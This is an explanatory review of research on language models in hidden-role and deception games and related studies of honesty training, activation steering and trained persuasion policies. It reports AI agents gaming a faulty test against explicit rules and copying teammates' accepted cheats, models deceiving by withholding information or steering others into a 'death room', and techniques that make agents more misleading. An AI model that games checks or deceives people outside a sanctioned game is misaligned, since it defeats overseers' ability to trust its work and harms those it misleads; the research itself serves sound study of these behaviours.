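Three years later, models could do far more than deny a murder. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel spent about $20,000 having them play Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. An evil team led by a Demon kills a player each night, and the good team wins by executing the Demon. Every player has a special role, and many roles provide information, some of it false. In the 386 games used to rank the models, copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team.

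GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranked first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. That gap means it wins about 92% of the games between them.

In one game, Astra played the evil team, and its Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that gets a hint about who is evil. An evil teammate, whose power worked even after death, privately called himself expendable and suggested that the Demon accuse him. The Demon did, and the village executed the teammate. A good player who could learn an executed player's role then confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The village took this as proof that the Demon was the Investigator. The Demon became the most trusted player, and evil won.

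In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team and Opus 4.6 played the good team. One of the good players was the Saint, whose execution makes the good team lose at once. The village had correctly identified the Demon, but another evil player could become the new Demon if he died. She worked this out in her private reasoning, then joined the calls to execute him. She added that if the game continued after his death, the player claiming to be the Saint must have been lying and should be executed next. The Saint agreed, and the Demon used his last words to hold the village to the deal. Her accusation against the Demon was true, like Ana's remarks in the invented village, but she used it to set up a false conclusion about the Saint.

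Patel picked these games because they were impressive, so they show that the models can carry out such a plot, but not how often. The models on the good side also made mistakes. In the first game, they found evidence that fitted the Demon's story and didn't ask whether an evil team would sacrifice one of its own to create it. In the second, the Saint accepted in advance that if the game continued, only one explanation would fit. Patel also sees limits in the models' planning and reasoning over a long game.

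The overall rating mixes skill at lying with skill at resisting lies, and these may not have contributed equally to Astra's lead. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a web-hosting company's blog post about the project, reports that OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic comes from the good side, where its models are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence, and that the two companies' models are nearly level on the evil side. If so, the top of this ranking is a poor guide to which company's models lie better. In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's tournament, the strongest models instead did especially well as impostors, but its teams, unlike Patel's, mixed different models.

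### Changing the goal or the memory

A researcher can change a prompted player's behaviour by editing its prompt. In *Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, researchers gave some Werewolf players personal goals that could conflict with their team's. The goals were benevolent, selfish or malicious. These players often achieved their personal goals, especially in the more powerful roles, and adapted their reasoning, talk and votes to pursue them.

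Players with different goals used the same weights, so the instructions determined whom the model worked for and against. A werewolf may likewise lie only because it is following its prompt, which is another reason not to treat its lies as evidence that the model is prone to deceive.

In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) edited the memory instead. The game has two werewolves, six villagers, a doctor and a Jester. The Jester is innocent but wins only if the others vote him out, so he has to look guilty. Everyone else loses if the Jester wins, so the werewolves should avoid voting for a player who seems too suspicious.

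After each game, a model reviewed the game from the Jester's point of view and added any new lessons to a file. The program pasted this file into the Jester's instructions for the next game. One of GPT-4.1's lessons was to accuse several players in quick succession to seem erratic. DeepSeek-V3.1's lessons were more focused, and 71% of them were about imitating a werewolf.

With the lessons, the Jester's win rate rose from 30% to 70% for DeepSeek and from 40% to 60% for Llama-3.3-70B, but fell from 70% to 60% for GPT-4.1. Mittal writes that learning helped the first two models and hurt the third, but each figure comes from only ten games, so GPT-4.1's drop is a difference of one game. The same named player was also the Jester in all of these games. When Mittal shuffled the roles and ran about 30 games with the lessons and about 30 without, GPT-4.1's win rate as Jester was higher with them,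 at 93.3% compared with 62.5%. There is no good evidence that the lessons hurt any model, and even DeepSeek's improvement is uncertain, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. The shuffled GPT-4.1 games are the best evidence that a page of notes can make a model noticeably better at misleading others.

Mittal also gives a reason to be careful about what a win proves. GPT-4.1's villagers won only 35% of games with the Jester, but won all 11 games in which another villager replaced it. Without the Jester, they could win by voting out whoever looked most suspicious, without thinking about what anyone wanted. GPT-4.1's werewolves made the same mistake in the original games, voting the Jester out on the first day 60% to 70% of the time and losing at once, despite a warning in their instructions.

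### What is left when the game ends

The probability that a language model gives a particular reply depends only on its weights and the text it reads. Prompted play adds rules, speeches and lessons to that text but doesn't change the weights. A new conversation starts without the added text, so the model is exactly as likely to lie in reply to a given question as if it had never played. If a model that has played Werewolf lies to a customer in a new conversation, the games can't be the cause.

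This holds only if the conversation is fresh. Some chatbots save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, so $x$ carries something over. A company can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, in which case $w$ has changed, though not because of the game.

Prompted play can still show what a model can already do. Astra's false Investigator shows that its weights, with suitable instructions, are enough to produce a coordinated deception that lasts for days of game time. Poor play is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. A model that plays the werewolf badly may need a better prompt, as GPT-4.1's improvement with the lessons suggests, or it may give away its role because of its honesty training, which is discussed in the next section. Prompted play is also a useful baseline for studies that change the weights. Zhang and colleagues,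 whose work comes later, ran prompt-only conditions alongside their training.

Prompted play can leave text behind. The best evidence on what happens next comes from programming, not from a hidden-role game. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. An agent could pass by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. The agents' weights stayed fixed throughout.

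Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Once that record contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too.

Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. In another experiment, a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. The figures were then 39% and 32%, and with 168 agents in each group, a gap that small could easily be chance.

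The weights were identical in all four groups, so the difference between 70% and 32% must come from the text the model was given. In the first experiment, the model could still read the accepted cheat when it began the second problem. Giving it only the notes removed most of the effect. Notes can still do harm, depending on what they contain. Mittal's file, which existed to preserve successful tricks, changed how GPT-4.1 played.

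Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. On one problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On another, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The same kind of exposure can therefore have a large effect on one task and none on another. But each agent worked on only one problem, so the second result doesn't show that a habit of cheating fades when the task changes.

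It is unclear how far this would apply to Werewolf. A model that has just finished a game as a werewolf has a conversation full of its own successful lies, and these might influence its answer if it is next asked to report honestly on some work. But the cheating in these experiments broke an explicit rule both times, while a werewolf's lies are allowed. The conversation also still contains the words "you are playing a game", which a model could take as a reason to treat the next task differently. O'Gara and Mittal scored only the games, so their results don't show whether the lies affect later tasks.

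Models also respond differently to the same text. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Since the set-up was the same, the explanation must involve the model itself, and Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may play a part. Vaid leaves open whether training a model on accepted cheats would cause lasting misalignment. The same question applies to training a model on a werewolf's winning speeches.

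## Whether honesty training handicaps deceptive roles

Developers train chatbots to be honest and harmless, while a werewolf has to lie and help kill villagers, so the training could plausibly make models worse werewolves. Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, attributes weak play to a conflict between deceptive roles and the honest, cooperative tendencies that training reinforces. If this is right, trained honesty carries over even to a game that allows lying, and win rates would understate how well the same model could deceive without that training.

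### Unwilling, unskilled or confused

Suppose a model plays Boris, and his reply to Chen's accusation gives him away. The model's training may make it unlikely to lie, even where the rules permit it. It may lie badly, telling a story that anyone can disprove. Or it may fail to separate its private information from what the other players know. Its instructions name Ana as Boris's partner, and it may refer to her as his partner even though the village hasn't read those instructions.

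Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the model a good lie to use, as Mirakhor's simulator does with its menu. A model that only lacks skill should then play better, while an unwilling one should still decline or confess. Stronger permission to deceive should help an unwilling model but do little for an unskilled one. To test for confusion, researchers could privately ask the model what each player knows, or check whether it also reveals secrets when it plays on the honest side, such as by saying that it is Merlin in Avalon. The best way to test whether honesty training causes the handicap is to compare the same model with and without that training.

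A model's willingness to deceive and its skill at deceiving can change separately. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) examines conversations in which an agent has a reason to mislead its partner. Fine-tuning a model towards honesty made it lie less often. Fine-tuning on examples graded for deception had no clear effect on how often it lied, but could make its lies more successful in the study's honest-control conversations.

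### Fascists in Secret Hitler

Bauer had five open models play Secret Hitler. Each model played at least 100 five-player games, taking one seat while simple bots took the other four. Each game had three liberals, one ordinary fascist and one Hitler. For comparison, Bauer collected about 1,000 games between experienced humans, most with seven players.

| Player | Wins as liberal | Wins as fascist | Wins as Hitler |
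|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.4% | 24.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.9% | 44.0% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.3% | 33.3% | 84.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 49.7% | 48.4% | 86.2% |
| R1 Distill 70B | 50.3% | 59.3% | 97.0% |
| Humans | 44.8% | 57.7% | 54.5% |

Bauer concludes that language models play fascists poorly. Four of the five won less often than humans in that role, but all five won far more often than humans as Hitler, who also has to hide his role. Bauer's explanation is that the best way to play Hitler is to act like the most agreeable liberal at the table, which models have learned to do very well. If honesty training does handicap models, it seems to hinder active manipulation more than concealment.

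The bots limit what these win rates can show about lying. Each bot keeps a reputation score for every other player and updates it based on that player's actions, such as the policies they enact. A language model writes the bots' chat, but nothing in Bauer's description suggests that a clever speech could change a bot's vote. The fascist results therefore mostly reflect the decisions made during the game.

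The bots do provide a rough baseline for those decisions. The fascist side won 59% of games when bots filled both its seats and Llama played a liberal, but 33% when Llama played the fascist. The corresponding figures were 50% and 48% for Qwen, and 50% and 59% for R1 Distill. As the fascist, Qwen and R1 Distill, the two reasoning models, did about as well as a bot or better, while Llama and both Gemma models did worse. The comparison is imprecise because the liberal side changes too, and because a model that plays 100 games is the fascist in only about 20 of them.

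DeepSeek made R1 Distill by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a stronger model's reasoning, which could explain the difference between the two models in two ways. The fine-tuning could have made R1 Distill better at playing the fascist role. It could also have undone some of Llama's honesty training, since fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

To measure deception in speech, Bauer had Llama 3.3 70B read each deceptive player's messages and actions after every round and guess its role. The reasoning models revealed their roles more than the others. Some of their private reasoning, especially Qwen's, ended up in the public chat. Sometimes the model included this reasoning in its message, and sometimes it reached the length limit before producing the marker that ends the private part. This is closest to losing track of who knows what, although much of the fault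 lies in how the program separated thoughts from speech. Such a leak is not evidence of reluctance to lie, because the model may have been planning a lie when its thoughts became public.

Games with a model lasted 7.6 to 8.4 rounds on average, compared with 12.9 for the human games. Bauer's summary attributes the difference to failed deception, but 56% to 68% of the games with a model ended with Hitler's election as chancellor, which is a win for the deceptive side. More likely explanations seem to be that the human games mostly had seven players and that the models voted to approve governments more often. Gemma 3 12B voted yes 94.8% of the time and the other models 55% to 69%, compared with 53.1% for humans.

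Bauer then tested whether prompting could improve Llama's play. Without any aids, Llama won 55.2% of its games as the fascist. A memory of its earlier thoughts raised this by 1.2 points, and a prompt describing its role's goals and typical behaviour lowered it by 1.0. Asking it to reason step by step before each action lowered it by 23.3 points, and excerpts from a strategy guide lowered it by 20.6. Each condition had so few fascist games that a single drop of this size could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain the pattern across conditions, because the three with step-by-step reasoning had win rates of 32%, 36% and 44%, while the three with neither reasoning nor the guide had 54% to 56%.

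Leaked thoughts probably don't explain that drop, because Llama reasoned this way only before actions and the bots respond to actions. Bauer suggests the model may overthink or lose important information in its own long text. Another possibility is that reminding itself it is a fascist makes the model play more openly like one, and so lose the bots' trust.

The study's evidence favors lack of skill over unwillingness to deceive. The models were also weak in tasks that required no deception. As liberals, only the two reasoning models identified other players' roles more accurately than the 37.5% expected from random guessing. In decisive moments from human games, Llama 3.3 70B cast the same vote as the human expert about 60% of the time, while a bot following a popular strategy guide did so about 85% of the time. The role prompt, which comes closest to added permission to deceive, did not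 help the fascist. Honesty training could still be a handicap, because Bauer tested no models without it and leaves that to future work.

These results are also dated. They come from Bauer's thesis *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, submitted in November 2025, which used models well behind the best of that time. Newer models sustained elaborate plots in the Blood on the Clocktower games described earlier, which suggests that any handicap has since shrunk.

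### Before and after instruction tuning

A base model is trained to predict text. Developers turn it into a chatbot by instruction tuning, which includes training it to be helpful, harmless and honest. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares two Llama base models with their instruction-tuned versions in four kinds of conversation: a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist encourages a patient to live healthily, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents bargain over a set of items. Unlike hidden-role games, these dialogue tasks have no secret teams, and the listener isn't told to be suspicious.

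The researchers measured how far each conversation moved the listener's beliefs away from the truth. If the facts are $\phi$, the listener's beliefs are $b^{0}$ before the conversation and $b^{n}$ after it, and the speaker makes $n$ statements, then the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi-b^{n}\rVert_1-\lVert \phi-b^{0}\rVert_1\right)$$

Suppose a house has no garage, and the buyer's belief that it has one rises from 50% to 90% over four statements. The error has grown by 0.4, which is divided by the four statements to give a score of 0.1 for that fact. A language model estimates the beliefs. In 60 conversations that people also rated for deception, the score's correlation with their ratings was 0.79, higher than that of four alternatives.

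The table shows the scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, when the instructions didn't mention deception.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, base → tuned | Llama 3.1 70B, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| House showing | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.20 → 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 → 0.13 | 0.52 → 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Bargaining | 0.33 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.31 |

Deception fell in the two cooperative tasks, nutrition and charity, and rose in the house showing, where misleading the buyer helps the seller. Abdulhai and colleagues write that tuned models often became more deceptive in bargaining too, but these scores show a fall for the smaller model and no change for the larger one. So only one task supports the claim that tuning increases deception where it helps the speaker. The 235% rise they report for the larger model in that task is also less precise than it sounds, because the percentage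 depends on the zero point of the rescaled score. That zero point is a convention, since the unscaled score is negative when a listener ends up better informed.

Even so, the house showing is a counterexample to the idea that instruction tuning makes models less deceptive in general. Tuning may have made them more deceptive here by making them better at the task. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the base models may not have engaged with the task's strategy, and a model that barely tries to sell a house has little reason to mislead anyone. In the bargaining task, they told the models to deceive, which is closer to a werewolf's situation. The tuned Llama models were more capable of deception there than their base versions. If tuning made them less willing to lie, its other effects outweighed this.

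Instruction tuning changes too much at once to isolate the effect of honesty. Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a Llama base model specifically to mislead the house buyer less. With reinforcement learning, its deception score fell from 0.42 to 0.11, and its reward as a seller fell from 0.52 to 0.40. The training itself, rather than honesty, may have caused the lower reward, because a model they trained to maximise reward, using a different algorithm, also ended up at 0.40. Fine-tuning on filtered examples lowered the deception score to 0.25 and left the reward at 0.52, so at least in this task, a model could become more honest without becoming a worse seller.

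### Making one model more honest

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change only a model's honesty. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, did this without changing the model's weights.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token at each layer of its network as a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers can be treated as coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the activations for honest and dishonest answers tend to occupy different regions of that space, a researcher can find the direction from one region to the other and push the activations that way while the model is writing. This technique is called activation steering, and the direction used here is called an honesty steering vector.

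To find the vector, Herbster and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios, none involving a game, in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in some code, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each question twice, once when told to report truthfully and once when told to deflect. The researchers averaged the activations over each answer and fitted a simple classifier to separate the honest answers from the dishonest ones. The classifier provides the honesty direction $\hat v$ and a threshold $m$ between the two groups.

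A token with activations $h$ has an honesty value of $\rho = h\cdot\hat v$. The method changes only tokens whose value is below the threshold. One version, which can be called target steering, moves each of them to a fixed honest value:

$$h' = h+(s-\rho)\,\hat v,\qquad s=\mu_{+}+\alpha\,\sigma_{+}$$

Here $\mu_{+}$ and $\sigma_{+}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest examples, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The other version, mirror steering, reflects the token across the threshold, so that tokens further below it get a larger push:

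$$h' = h+2\alpha\,(m-\rho)\,\hat v$$

Suppose the threshold is 2 and the honest examples average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A token with a value of 1 would move to 5 under target steering with $\alpha=2$, and to 3 under mirror steering with $\alpha=1$. A token at 2.5 would not change. The strengths that worked best on Llama 3.3 70B were much higher, at 4 for mirror steering and 36 for target steering, which moved tokens to 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest example.

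Steering worked well outside the training scenarios. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with target steering and to 75.5% with mirror steering. In Among Us, where only the two impostors were steered, their win rate dropped from 51% to 5% with target steering and to 20% with mirror steering.

Some of that drop may have nothing to do with honesty. Target steering also made Llama worse at ordinary tasks, because it unnecessarily steered many neutral tokens that fell below the threshold, and a less capable impostor would lose more games anyway. Mirror steering preserved Llama's general abilities best, so the fall from 51% to 20% under that method is the safer estimate. Crewmates also won more often when the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3.6-27B, which target steering did not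 make worse at ordinary tasks. The win rates don't show what the steered impostors did differently. They may have confessed at meetings or stopped killing crewmates.

The other method, Continuous Adversarial Training for Consistent Honesty (CATCH), does train weights, but only a small set added to the model's original ones, which stay fixed. Chang and colleagues (2026) developed it from a technique for making models resist harmful requests, which *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) introduced. Before a model processes a prompt, it converts each token into numbers. An adversarial algorithm alters these numbers slightly to make a dishonest answer more likely. These changes can be smaller than any that rewording the prompt could produce. Training then adjusts the added weights so that the model gives the honest answer anyway and becomes less likely to give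 the dishonest one.

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) report in *Four Bridges* that CATCH matches selective steering in Among Us and on MASK, and that it reduces the model's usefulness less. CATCH is trained on the same data used to make the steering vector, so the two methods' similar results are not fully independent.

The impostor results show that making a model more honest in general can ruin its play in a deceptive role, even when the rules permit deception. But the untreated Llama impostors won half their games against crewmates, so any honesty training Llama already had did not stop them from competing. Because the results come from a large increase in honesty, they provide little evidence about the effect of an ordinary chatbot's honesty training.

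Some models can become more honest and still say false things on request when doing so is acceptable, while others seem to lose much of the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable falsehoods. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) includes a test of legitimate falsehoods, in which a model fails if it refuses or, for example, has a character admit that a claim is false. Steering lowered a Llama model's score on this test by 33 percentage points, but lowered the other models' scores by at most 4. Simply instructing models to be honest lowered the scores of two of them by 13 and 17 points.

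### Deception without a deceptive role

An impostor's instructions practically require it to deceive. To measure how often models deceive when they have a choice, Casey and colleagues designed Four Bridges, a game with no deceptive role. Four agents must each pick one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and the fourth is a "death room" that only one agent can identify. An agent alone in a food room gets two points, two agents who share one get a point each, and larger groups get nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. The informed agent can tell the others which room is the death room and still end up alone with food, so it doesn't have to deceive to get the top score.

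Eight frontier models each played the informed agent 49 times. They behaved deceptively in 73% of all runs. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The two Claude models usually suggested the death room to another agent, while Grok mostly stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone there.

Casey and colleagues count withholding useful information as deception, so the 73% is not a rate of lying. They classified only one of the 392 runs under false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. In a variation, they told all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was. Deception then dropped sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% in GPT-5.6 Sol. False statements became more common, appearing in 42 runs, 28 of them Grok's. Nearly all of these statements were denials of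 having the information.

This pattern fits the results from Secret Hitler, where models were best in the role that mostly requires concealment. Honesty training may restrain models from lying outright when asked, but do much less to stop them from keeping quiet or steering others towards a bad choice. That is only a guess, since the variation also changed what the other agents said and how readily they believed warnings. The models also already had some licence to deceive, because they were told to maximise their scores and the informed agent was told that its knowledge was secret.

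Casey and colleagues then tested the two honesty methods on Qwen3.6-27B, with three copies of another model as the uninformed agents. Without treatment, Qwen behaved deceptively in 86% of 49 runs. Target steering reduced this to 67%, 35%, 4% and 0% at $\alpha$ values of 0, 12, 24 and 36, respectively. (Even at 0, the method moves low-scoring tokens to the honest average.) CATCH reduced it to 6%, or three runs, which is too close to 0% to show that steering works better.

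Being honest lowered Qwen's score. It was alone in a food room in 80% of the untreated runs, but in only 27% with the strongest steering and 37% with CATCH. The researchers found no sign that either method damaged its play in other ways, although they couldn't rule this out. Part of the loss came from the other agents, which responded faster than Qwen and could use its warning to claim a food room first. This is still a handicap due to honesty, because a model that keeps the secret doesn't give its rivals this chance.

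### Why game lies need not spread the same way

In both Among Us and Four Bridges, researchers instilled honesty in a model with examples from outside the game, and this changed what the model did inside it. These experiments do not support the reverse conclusion, that a model trained to lie in games will lie elsewhere.

Researchers designed the honesty methods to be general. They contrasted honest and dishonest answers across 50 situations, then applied the resulting change regardless of what the model was doing. Target steering pushes a low-scoring token in the honest direction whether the model is playing an impostor or a customer-service agent. The effects of training on games may not generalize as broadly, because a model may learn to lie only when its role calls for it.

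A direction that separates honest from dishonest reports about mistakes at work also affects play as an impostor, so the model's behaviour in both settings seems to depend on some of the same internal mechanisms. This makes it more plausible that deception learned in games would carry over. Game training could alter those shared mechanisms and so affect the model's reports too, or it could change only how the model responds to the words "you are an impostor". Neither Herbster and colleagues nor Casey and colleagues trained a model to win by deceiving, so their experiments don't show which would happen.

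## Training a policy beside a fixed language model

In some agents, training changes only a small program that works beside the language model. Researchers call this program a policy when it chooses actions. Xu and colleagues chose this design because fine-tuning the language model would have taken far more data and computing power. The design also works with commercial models.

### Correcting a model's habits

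Xu and colleagues began by asking GPT-4 to work out the best strategy for rock-paper-scissors and then pick a move. In all 100 games, it correctly reasoned that it should choose at random, yet it clearly favoured Rock. An opponent could exploit this by always playing Paper.

A prompted model had similar habits in Werewolf. On the first night, the Werewolves know nothing useful about the other players, so they should choose a victim at random. The model favoured Player 0, whom the Doctor could then protect. As the Doctor, it protected someone else 38% of the time, although that person might be a Werewolf and protecting itself was safer. As a Villager, it abstained 69% of the time when two players claimed to be the Seer, even though one of them was almost certainly a Werewolf.

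Later models also don't fully use what they infer when choosing actions. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested three open models on games with hidden information. They used the models' internal activations to estimate what each model had inferred about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card. Acting optimally on those estimates would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games.

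The agent that Xu and colleagues built for Werewolf makes each decision in three steps. First, the language model sorts what has happened into facts, probable truths and probable deceptions, and guesses every player's role. It then proposes three different actions. If the agent were playing Boris in the invented village, it might propose claiming to be the Seer, casting suspicion on Dora, or saying very little. Finally, the policy turns the situation and the proposed actions into lists of numbers, gives each action a probability, and picks one.

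The policy earned 100 points for a win and lost 100 for a defeat. Smaller rewards, such as five points for the Werewolves when the village voted out an innocent player, sped up training. None of the rewards was for lying itself. In each training game, four players used the current policy, while the other three used earlier versions of it or were agents prompted to play in a fixed style, such as that of a quiet follower or an aggressive accuser.

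The trained agent protected itself 94% of the time as the Doctor and chose its first victim almost at random as a Werewolf. Against copies of the full agent, it won 70% of games as the Werewolves and 30% as the Villagers. When the language model, rather than the policy, chose among the three candidate actions, these figures fell to 61% and 23%. They were about the same when the language model proposed only one action, so the extra candidates helped only when the policy chose among them.

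It is less clear that the policy learned to pick better lies. The Werewolves won 66% of games when the policy chose only kills and votes, so choosing speeches may have added the last four points, but the reported uncertainty on these figures is three to five points. The policy could also have improved the speeches just by avoiding blunders. The language model sometimes revealed its role in a speech after reasoning privately as a Werewolf, and the policy could pick a different candidate. The agent as a whole can therefore get better at deceiving without the language model getting better at lying.

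### People and newer models

Xu and colleagues recruited 160 people to compare the agent with human players. The table shows how often one player won when the other six were human.

| Player | Wins as Villager | Wins as Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 29% | 54% |
| Agent with the trained policy | 36% | 67% |
| Human | 38% | 66% |

They describe this as human-level play. Each figure comes from about 100 games, so a real difference of ten points could have gone unnoticed. Participants had to be adults and fluent in English but did not need experience with Werewolf, so the result concerns ordinary players. The participants knew which player was the AI.

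The policy may help newer models less, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) retested the design with Gemini 2.5 Flash in games that mixed several kinds of agent. The design won 36.7% of its games, compared with 35.0% for a plain prompted agent, and did slightly worse as a Werewolf. Perhaps the newer model made fewer recurring mistakes for the policy to correct. But in 80 games that each included one human, the gap was much larger, at 39.0% to 20.7%.

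### Choosing a tactic

A policy can also decide what kind of speech to make and leave the wording to the language model. Jin, Wang and colleagues built an agent like this for One Night Werewolf in *Learning to Discuss Strategically* (2024). They first analysed a tiny version of the game to show why discussion matters.

This version has two Werewolves and a Robber, who may swap cards with one of them. The Robber then joins the Werewolf side, and the player who lost the Werewolf card joins the village side without being told. Jin and colleagues looked for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player, given their beliefs, can do better by changing only their own strategy.

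Without discussion, there is an equilibrium in which the Robber always wins. The Robber swaps cards with one of the two Werewolves at random. Suppose the Robber takes Player 1's card. The two original Werewolves vote for each other, because each may have lost their card and joined the village side. The Robber also votes for Player 1, who is now on the village side and is eliminated with two votes. The Werewolf side, which now includes the Robber, wins.

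With discussion, the result depends on what the original Werewolves believe about the Robber's night. Let $\alpha$ be the probability they give to the Robber having kept its own card. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the Robber's expected payoff in the equilibria that Jin and colleagues found is

$$1+\frac{1}{2\alpha}-\frac{1}{4\alpha^2}, \qquad \tfrac14\le\alpha\le\tfrac12$$

If $\alpha$ is a quarter, both Werewolves vote for the Robber, and the Robber loses. If $\alpha$ is a half, they vote for each other, and the Robber wins. Neither result depends on what the Robber actually did. The Robber therefore only needs them to think there is an even chance that it kept its card.

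The analysis takes the beliefs after the discussion as given, so it doesn't show that any particular speech would produce them. Werewolves who know what the Robber wants them to think have a reason to ignore what the Robber says. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that if everyone ignores the discussion, the earlier equilibrium still holds.

The agent can make three kinds of speech: giving evidence, accusing someone, and defending itself or another player. Each has an honest and a deceptive form, which makes six tactics. The language model first generates an assessment of each player's role. The policy then selects a tactic, such as "Honest Evidence" or "Deceptive Accusation", and a prompt instructs the language model to write a speech that follows it. For deceptive evidence, the prompt calls for misleading information that conflicts with what the player knows or believes.

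The policy learned from records of 120 games between copies of GPT-4, without playing any new games. Each choice of tactic scored +1 if the player won the game and -1 if the player lost. Training took about two and a half hours on one consumer graphics card.

In those records, GPT-4 already varied how often it deceived by role. It chose a deceptive tactic in about 75% of its turns when it started as a Werewolf and 2% when it started as a Villager. For the Robber, who may discover that it has become a Werewolf, the figure was 23%. Jin and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the trained policy, so it is unclear whether training made the agent deceive more often or only at better moments.

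They then tested the agent in one seat of a five-player game, with prompted agents in the other four. The tested agent always ran on Gemini.

| How the agent chose its tactic | Wins against Gemini players | Wins against GPT-4 players |
|---|---|---|
| No tactic | 40% | 32% |
| At random | 37% | 32% |
| Language model chose | 62% | 37% |
| Trained policy chose | 70% | 50% |

Each figure comes from only 30 games, so the trained policy's lead over the language model's own choices is about two games in one column and four in the other. In separate tests where a whole team used the same kind of agent, the policy helped the village side more than the Werewolf side. The researchers suggest that the Werewolves had less room to improve because they already tended to win.

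### Rewriting the speech

The Stackelberg Speaker takes its name from a model of competition in which a leader moves first and plans for the follower's response. Zhang and colleagues treat each speaker as the leader and the next speaker as the follower. In their system, a commercial language model drafts a speech, and a second model, the Refiner, rewrites it to be more persuasive. The other players see only the rewritten version.

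The Refiner consists of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. Training adjusts only the adapter, leaving Qwen's original weights and the drafting model fixed.

For each speech $u$ in training, the drafting model lists three replies $r^+$ that the speaker would like to hear next and three replies $r^-$ that the speaker would not. A third, larger model, also fixed, estimates how likely each reply would be after $u$. The reward is

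$$R(u)=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\log P(r_k^+\mid u)-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\log P(r_k^-\mid u)$$

The Refiner writes eight versions of each speech, and training makes the versions with higher rewards more likely. If one version makes a wanted reply twice as likely as another, and changes nothing else, its reward is higher by log 2, or about 0.69. The reward doesn't depend on whether a speech is true, so the same training can make an honest Seer more convincing and a Werewolf more misleading.

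In one Avalon example, an evil player claims in the draft that he is good and won't make the mission fail. In the Refiner's version, he argues that including him would provide useful information either way, and he promises to play a success card. The lie was already in the drafting model's version, and the Refiner supported it with a better argument. The next player agreed, but he was also evil, so the example doesn't show that the speech fooled anyone.

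Training the Refiner, which changed a language model's weights, made the agent considerably better at a deceptive role in Avalon. Playing evil against a team of plain prompted agents, the drafting model won 16% of games on its own, 20% when an untrained Refiner (Qwen) rewrote its speeches, and 46% when the trained Refiner did. Each figure comes from 50 games, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 20% and 46%. In Werewolf, the Villagers improved much more than the Werewolves, whose win rate was already above 80%.

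Zhang and colleagues also report gains in Sotopia, a simulation of everyday social situations, and in bargaining over products. For example, buyers with a Refiner closed 46.8% of deals, compared with 33.2% for buyers without one. But they trained new Refiners on conversations from those tasks, so the results show that the training method works outside hidden-role games, not that a Refiner trained on Werewolf becomes manipulative elsewhere.

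### Detecting evil players with a graph

In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) moved a different task, working out who is evil in Avalon, out of the language model. Suppose two of five players are evil, a mission with Alice and Bob fails, and another with Carol and Dave also fails. Each pair must contain an evil player, so Eve is good. Smaller reasoning models got this wrong.

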